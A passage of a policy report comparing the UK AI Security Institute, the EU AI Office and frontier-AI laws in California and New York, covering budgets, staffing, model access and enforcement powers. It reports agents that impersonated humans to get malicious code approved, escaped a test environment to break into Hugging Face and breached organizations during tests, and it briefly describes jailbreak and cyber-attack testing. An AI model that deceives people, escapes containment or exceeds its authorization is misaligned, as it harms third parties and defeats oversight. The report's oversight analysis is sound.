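The institute's place in government is less settled. In June 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke expected it to become an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers (*Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*). A year later the institute's website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped DSIT and merged its responsibilities into a department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The institute's testers now seem to have the same potential conflict of interest as their American colleagues in the Commerce Department, since their parent department exists largely to help companies grow.

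### What each funding figure covers

The government announced £240 million for the institute in June 2025, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported, and DSIT's plans, published that October, spread the money over four later years (DSIT, 2025). An article in Mint says the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Both numbers come from official plans, but presenting them together this way could suggest that the institute received almost four years' money in one.

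| Figure | Period |
|---|---|
| £100 million | Start-up money from 2023, not an annual budget |
| £66 million | The financial year 2025/26, which ended in March 2026 |
| £240 million | Four financial years, 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year |
| £120 million | Additional money in the October 2026 Budget, with no period in the announcement |

Before the Budget, the institute faced a 9 percent cut, followed by three years of fixed funding whose value inflation would have reduced. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. The institute's website still listed £66 million a year in June 2026, after the lower figure had taken effect. The New York Times report gives total government backing of £360 million. That equals £240 million plus £120 million, but the report appeared five months before the Budget, so its total must have been calculated another way.

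HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The money would raise the institute's annual budget to £100 million if it were spread evenly over the three years from April 2027. If the period is longer, or part of the money pays for buildings or computers, staff and testing could grow much less.

The fairest comparison with the United States uses one year and one type of funding. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is $88 million, nearly nine times the $10 million that Congress gave the US center for fiscal year 2026. Transformer put the ratio at almost six because it included the center's loan, which brought the US total to $15 million. With the planned £60 million, the British institute would have eight times the center's appropriation, or a little over five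 times its funding with the loan. The two financial years start six months apart, but this matters little with a gap that large.

These ratios still don't measure everything the two offices can use. The institute spends some of its money on grants to outside researchers rather than on its own testing. It also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which its budget probably does not cover.

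### Recruiting without matching company pay

The government does not seem to publish a consistent headcount by year. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while the institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff, plus people in policy, operations and strategy. The website's figure is probably more accurate, since the reporters may have counted only researchers.

Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service, but many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". The institute offers staff early access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence services. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology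 job in San Francisco.

These attractions help with recruitment but don't prove that people stay, and there appears to be no public figure for staff turnover. The institute has at least had an orderly succession of leaders, while the US center lost two directors in four months. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director until Henry de Zoete took over in 2026. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI, so the staff had a direct route to the top of government without a statute.

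Hiring from industry brings conflicts of interest as well as skill. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. Governments should require people in charge of testing to sell such stakes, but they will have fewer candidates as a result, because few experts will give up gains that large.

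### The 32-step attack

A test from spring 2026 illustrates the expertise the institute has built up. Its staff had designed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In April and May they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

A long attack is a harder test than a list of separate hacking problems because mistakes accumulate. If a model succeeded at each step 95 percent of the time and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps in only 19 percent of attempts (0.95³²). At 99 percent per step, it would complete them in 72 percent. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and a tester who looked only at separate problems might miss the change. These figures are only an illustration, since models can often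 retry a failed step.

Building such a test takes people who know how real intrusions unfold and can judge how long each part would take a professional. The staff can then run it on every new model and compare the results across companies, which a developer cannot easily do with its competitors' unreleased models. The institute also published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview only six days after Anthropic announced the model.

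The test is a limited forecast of real attacks, because a fast model may not be a reliable one and a simulated network may lack defenders who notice an intruder and respond. The results also depend on how much computing power the test uses. In July the institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This is a serious problem for an office on a fixed budget, because £60 million will pay for fewer informative tests every year if each new model needs a longer and costlier one.

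### Models on loan

The institute gets its models through voluntary agreements with developers. Companies have reason to cooperate because its staff find weaknesses that the companies missed, and because a favorable result from a government laboratory is useful when customers or ministers ask about safety. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos. By August, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had told Reuters that no other country outside the United States could test nearly every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

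This access covers finished or nearly finished models more than the work behind them. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models. Perhaps companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details, but in any case they decide what to share.

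In September 2026 the arrangement partly failed. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute, and de Zoete told a House of Commons committee that no organization outside the United States had received it. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller versions of GPT-6. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

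The loss of access was not total, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, before its release. Narayan lobbied Washington, which reversed its position in October, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On October 12 he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was careful not to promise that the access would last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

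A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a company under an export-control order like the one Anthropic received in June could not give its model to British testers, so it would have to stay out of the British market. Narayan lobbied the US government directly, and a British statute could not have replaced that.

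### Where the findings go

The institute reports most findings to the developer first. Davies' team recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. When the team reports such weaknesses, the company tries to fix them and tells the team what it has changed. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none from the US center. These mentions are better evidence of influence than a ministerial speech, though companies choose which findings to mention.

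Other parts of the British government also use the institute's work. In their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (April 15, 2026), ministers cited the institute's Mythos tests and warned that AI was making rare hacking skills widely available. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defense. Cutting the institute would therefore hurt other departments too, which gives it some of the varied support that Carpenter emphasized.

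In August, the institute's staff also disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorized actions during its cyber tests. The Indian Express describes the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code that would run on a live website. The attempts failed and the staff stopped them, but the agents had reached real people and organizations from inside a government test. The institute deserves credit for publishing this, but no outside inspector was responsible for discovering the incidents if it had kept them quiet.

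Parliament has had trouble examining the institute. In January 2026 Narayan was asked which companies had provided models before release, and he replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September Byrne complained to de Zoete that his committee had waited almost two months for an answer to its request to meet the institute, which then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Some secrecy protects national security and companies' trust, but a statute could require an annual report to Parliament that leaves out dangerous test results.

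### The bill that has not arrived

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative plans, Labour said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), Parliament was to see a draft bill by the end of 2024, and the government later talked of a consultation in the autumn of 2025. Neither had appeared by March 2026.

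Burnham's arrival did not immediately change this. The government's AI update of September 7 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation and a single regulator. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security by getting around human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

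Ministers' language grew firmer in October. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and proposed strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to require organizations to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also pointed out that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and water companies.

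At the end of November Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his plans for a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement under Britain's presidency of the G20. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, so more than two years after the King's Speech the government was still relying on voluntary cooperation.

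### The National Agentic Security Unit

The October Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security (2026). The unit makes sense after the summer's incidents, because testing a model before release does not help contain an agent already inside a hospital's network.

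The government has announced funding and a purpose for the unit, but apparently no legal powers. It also does not seem to have explained how the unit will divide the work with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which Narayan had asked two weeks earlier to develop ways of containing such incidents.

Suppose an agent built on an American company's model starts copying patient records from a British hospital. The hospital could invite the unit in, give it the network logs and disconnect its own machines. But the unit would need help from the developer or the company running the agent's servers to see what instructions the agent had received, or to stop it from continuing on servers elsewhere. If either refused, the unit would have to rely on the police, the courts or another agency with powers of its own. The government has also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models,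 according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The amended cyber bill could help by requiring that reports from affected organizations reach the unit. But if Polo's reading is right and the developers have no duty to report, officials may learn about an escaped agent only after it has reached a victim.

### Whether success weakens the case for a law

The institute may have made it easier for ministers to delay legislation. In August, Narayan said Britain could regulate if its voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. By that standard, every successful test gives ministers a reason to wait. Westminster Brief records that when an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure that companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan named the institute first.

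Like the governments Pierson studied, Britain responded to the crises of 2026 with the administrative tools it already had, a respected testing office and strong cyber agencies. The Budget expanded both after AI agents broke into real systems and AI models then found critical flaws in the widely used programming language PHP. The institute's supporters had hoped that a crisis would lead to stronger powers, but so far the crises have mostly led to more funding.

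This evidence is not enough to blame the institute for the missing bill. The institute already existed and was well regarded when Labour promised the law. Ministers had other reasons to hesitate, including their hopes for AI investment and a US president who dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Congress has not passed a frontier AI law either, although the US center is much weaker, so governments can delay without a strong institute. The institute's work has also given advocates of a law some of their best evidence. Burnham issued his November warning after talking to its staff, and asked them to publish their briefing letter to him.

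On the merits, the institute's success strengthens the case for a statute. It has largely answered the common objection that officials would not understand the frontier AI they were regulating. Its staff can test models well enough for developers to act on what they find. They still cannot demand a model, see how a company trained it or delay its release, and they would need legal powers, rather than more skill, to do so.

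The best argument for leaving the institute without a statute is that developers may share more with testers who cannot punish them. If a law made it an enforcement agency, companies might send lawyers to meetings where they now send engineers. But Parliament could give enforcement to a separate regulator and leave the testers' role mostly unchanged. Britain's review of new medicines also began as a voluntary scheme before Parliament made it compulsory. A modest first law could give the institute a right to test any frontier model offered in Britain before release. Developers that already cooperate would have to change little, and a company that later stopped cooperating would have to give up its British customers.

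## The EU AI Office: an office backed by a statute

The European AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which unveiled it on May 29, 2024, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. The EU's AI Act entered into force two months later. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able, through the Office, to demand information from developers, examine their models and, in an extreme case, order a model off the European market. The UK institute has more experience testing models but has none of these powers.

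### Part of the Commission, with a law behind it

The Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, under Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission lists six units in the Office, some of which promote research and innovation, so the officials who enforce the rules on developers work alongside others whose job is to get more AI built in Europe. The Commission also decides how many people work there. But the AI Act assigns the powers, and removing them would take new legislation from the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, so no single politician could end the Office's work the way a US commerce secretary could end the American center's.

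Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Both sets of duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

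### From a question to a recall

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the enforcement powers as a sequence that becomes more severe.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Require documentation, training data summaries and other evidence of compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the model and its source code |
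| Corrective measures | 93 | Require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit or end a model's availability in the EU |
| Fines | 101 | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop amateurs from using a new model to attack hospitals. The Office could ask for the test results supporting the claim. If they were inadequate, it could test the model itself, usually after a "structured dialogue" with the company about the company's testing. If the safeguards failed, the developer might offer to strengthen them, and the Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the case. The Commission would need to consider a recall only if the company refused or the danger was too serious to fix while the model stayed on the market.

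A company can be fined at any stage, because refusing to answer is itself an offense. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but those figures seem to come from Article 99, which covers AI systems. Article 101, which covers models, sets a 3 percent ceiling for these failures, the same as for other violations. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

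These powers do not include licensing, so a developer can release a model in Europe before the Office has tested it. Officials may then spend their first weeks with a dangerous model learning what its users already know.

### Borrowing expertise

In 2024 no regulator had written detailed safety rules for general-purpose models, and the Office was still hiring people who might have written them. It therefore relied on outsiders to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet their duties.

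Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led working groups and wrote drafts of the Code from autumn 2024. About a thousand participants contributed, including companies, researchers and campaigners. The experts finished on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

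By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more questions, although signing does not prove that a company complies with the law.

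This was a sensible way for a small office to get a competent rulebook quickly. Checking whether companies follow it is a different job, and the drafters' work ended when they delivered the text. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the most demanding duties still rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

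The Act also provides a longer-lasting source of outside advice, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model. The Commission can then appoint panel members to test it.

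An alert lets specialists outside the civil service put a danger formally on record, though it does not oblige the Commission to act. Officials who ignored a warning that later proved right would find their inaction hard to justify. American testers have no comparable way to bypass their political superiors. The panel had a chair and a vice-chair by November 2026, but there seems to be no public report of an alert so far.

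### Seventy people and a growing list of jobs

Published staff figures for the Office look inconsistent mainly because they count different groups.

| Date | Who was counted | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Whole Office | More than 125 |
| June 2026 | Whole Office | More than 140 |
| June 2026 | AI safety unit | More than 40 |
| July 2026 | Unit that evaluates models | 36 |
| Summer 2026 | Safety unit plus regulation and compliance unit | 71 |

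The June figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That could be anywhere from about twenty people to nearly the whole unit. The July count comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

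Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which also gives the figure of 71, reports that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion of 38 people as enforcement began. These are probably the same jobs, expected later than the AP article suggested. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 110 people.

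That would still be well below what outside critics recommend. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the two units. The European Business Review called for the same and noted that Virkkunen had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Pour Demain, a policy organization, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

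The Office has trouble recruiting, and pay is only part of the reason. Transformer found it advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, when the best technical staff at AI companies could earn millions. EU employees pay little tax, which narrows the gap slightly. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute can pay more and hire from almost any country.

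These obstacles delayed senior appointments too. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the following autumn the Office still had no adviser and no head of its safety unit. By August 2026 the Commission had named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser.

The Office's budget is less clear. Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compares it with the British institute's £100 million in start-up money. There appears to be no published annual figure for the Office's enforcement work alone.

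Subtracting the safety unit from the 71 leaves 30 to 35 people for regulation and compliance. In August 2026 the Office sent copyright and transparency questions to more than 30 companies, about one for each of those people. The same staff also have to coordinate how 27 countries apply the rest of the Act. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the whole Office before EU legislators added more in July 2026.

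### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed the Act's rules on high-risk AI but not enforcement against general-purpose models. The high-risk rules will apply to uses such as hiring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The delay is relevant to the debate over whether to build institutions or win binding rules first. The EU had already adopted binding rules, but had to postpone some of them because the institutions and standards were not ready.

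The Omnibus also gave the Office more to supervise. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the product a company builds around one. The Office now has sole responsibility for two kinds of system:

- systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves

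ChatGPT qualifies on both counts, because OpenAI makes the model and the chatbot, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. If an unrelated Dutch company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the Dutch authorities supervise the tool. National authorities also supervise systems in several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and courts, even when the same company develops the model and the system.

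For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can also charge companies for the cost of investigating violations. But the leading American developers do most of their work in the United States. The Office can request documents from there, but it cannot inspect their American laboratories.

Each new power adds to the Office's work. When a national authority refers a suspected violation, the Office must announce within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. It will also receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems under its supervision, and oversee some checks on systems before they go on sale. Much of this work will begin only when the delayed rules apply, which gives the Commission time to hire.

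The Omnibus requires the Office to have "adequate resources", and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But it gives no figures, and the requirement doesn't change the EU's normal budget process. A member of the European Parliament can quote the clause in a budget debate, though it would be hard to prove that any particular sum was inadequate.

### The first four months of enforcement

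The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and August 29 was a Saturday.

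One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to the 30-odd companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office.

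The August requests were probably binding, despite their title, "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, though it can be fined if it replies and misleads officials. The August requests concerned models, which fall under Article 91, and Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. Virkkunen had also told Parliament in June that answering would become mandatory.

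Two incidents made the questions urgent. In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during security tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found the documents the companies had shared voluntarily insufficient. When Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October, her description closely matched the August questions, so she was probably confirming who had received those rather than announcing new ones.

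It is unclear how far the Act covers such incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times called the Hugging Face break-in a murky area for enforcement. OpenAI could argue that the agents were in an internal test. The Commission could reply that one of the models involved, Sol, was OpenAI's flagship and seems to have been on public sale by then, and that a developer has to manage its model's risks wherever they appear. If OpenAI's argument prevailed, the Office would have the least authority before a model's release, when some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened.

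By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. There was still no public sign that it had formally evaluated a model, ordered a corrective measure or imposed a fine under these powers.

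On December 2 a ban took effect on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The Office shares enforcement with national authorities. The same day, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That law suited questions about app stores and online platforms, and the Commission had been enforcing it since 2023.

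### Whether legal powers attract skill and information

Advocates of binding rules often argue that experts want to work where their findings have consequences. The Office has had some success in recruiting such experts. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, was the first member of its safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz left the UK institute to join.

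But at least two people had moved from the Office to the UK institute by autumn 2025. The institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, though it had no law to enforce. The Office paid less, hired more slowly and had a citizenship rule. Legal powers may still help recruitment, but the comparison suggests that such practical disadvantages can easily outweigh the attraction of a strong mandate. The Commission could fix some of these problems without changing the AI Act, most obviously by hiring faster.

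The claim is better supported when it comes to obtaining information. The companies that received copyright questions in August had stayed out of informal talks, so voluntary methods had already failed with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents, and the Office could insist on more when it found these inadequate. American and British testers have no right to insist on more if a developer stops cooperating.

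The Office also created a way to learn what companies don't tell it. Engineers and contractors can report violations through an anonymous inbox and answer follow-up questions without revealing their identity, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. Both channels may be especially useful to a small office because they can help it decide where to look.

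Access to models is less certain. The EU's best-known access to a frontier model came before the powers took effect, when Anthropic voluntarily offered its Mythos model to a different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In September a Commission spokesperson declined to discuss which models it might test. The British institute had tested many unreleased models by then, though that access had just proved fragile. Article 92 should eventually give the Office a firmer right to access, but only an actual evaluation will show how quickly a reluctant company hands over a model.

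### Whether the powers will go unused

The Office sent formal questions three weeks after enforcement began and followed them up. Critics of the Act warn that powers mean little without enough staff or political support. They were wrong if they meant that the Office would not act at all, but a narrower version of their warning has held up so far, because the Office has used only its least demanding powers.

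A few lawyers and engineers can write a good list of questions, but evaluating a frontier model takes secure computers, private tests and people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities or the testers have failed to find them. In September the Commission was still building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Panel members could help, but few people are qualified to assess frontier models. Staff shortages will therefore limit evaluations under Article 92 long before they prevent the Office from sending requests for information.

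They also force choices about which harms to pursue. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* against spending all the enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She is right that headlines don't reflect the full range of risks. But with about forty people in the safety unit, the Office probably has to concentrate on the few developers whose models could do the most damage.

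Political support is mixed. Virkkunen has promised to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply, but Voss, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite that pressure, at least when it has an experienced enforcement team and a well-prepared case.

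Four months is too short a time to treat the lack of AI Act fines as a sign of weakness. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, but issued no fines in the first year. The team enforcing that act was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the AI Act's first year. An order to fix a model could achieve more than a fine that OpenAI or Google can easily afford, but the Office will need solid evidence of its own before it can defend such an order in court.

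## State offices and reporting channels in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has never required frontier AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the government, but three states have passed laws that do. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. California's reports go to its emergency agency and New York's will go to its regulator of banks and insurers, so both states have had to build expertise in frontier AI inside agencies that exist for other purposes.

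The California and New York laws both cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both add duties for large developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical transparency reports and identical frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The laws differ more in which offices they rely on and what those offices can do.

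| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
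| Summaries of risks from models used internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office accepts |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept federal reporting standards as a substitute | General power to carry out the act, including new reporting duties |
| Maximum penalty in court | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
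| First annual summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

### California's incident channel

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
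- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the list of reportable incidents is narrow. When agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody seems to have been hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. OpenAI's duty to report would have depended mainly on whether the agents had also deceived OpenAI, and the company would have been the first to judge that.

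An incident report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the attorney general can pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. Journalists and researchers can't obtain the reports through a public records request.

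Critics in CalMatters (2025) say California's law falls short however well officials enforce it, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination. That complaint about scope is fair, but secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to stronger rules, because Cal OES must anonymize and aggregate the information in its annual report to the Legislature and governor. If only two companies reported incidents in a year, the office might have to remove nearly everything useful to legislators. Cal OES can send individual reports to the Legislature, but it does not have to.

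California's reporting channel is open. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk. The page doesn't show how many reports have been received or how many people read them, so the office's first annual summary should be the earliest official indication of how much the channel is used. SB 53 created no new unit to do this work and no fee to fund it.

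Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only large developers face them. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine if they don't. The attorney general also receives disclosures from whistleblowers. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and they can sue a developer that retaliates. Because companies decide which incidents qualify for reporting, the state may be most likely to learn of wrongly omitted ones from these employees.

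SB 53 also has a partial remedy for drift, Mahoney and Thelen's term for a rule losing its effect as the world changes. Every year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the department invited public comments until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether outsiders could check that a model meets the definition. The department cannot change a threshold itself, but it can propose a specific amendment to legislators before the law is badly out of date.

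The remaining part of SB 53 concerns CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research that could have given the state technical resources of its own. The law assigns the cluster's design to a consortium of 14 unpaid members, which dissolves once it delivers its report. This section takes effect only if the Legislature appropriates money for it, and building the cluster would require additional money.

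### New York's office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in 2025, and the Legislature amended it before it took effect. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), makes an office in the Department of Financial Services responsible for carrying out the law. Hochul's administration named the office DIGIT.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This is registration rather than licensing, since the law does not let DIGIT turn a company away because its model is dangerous.

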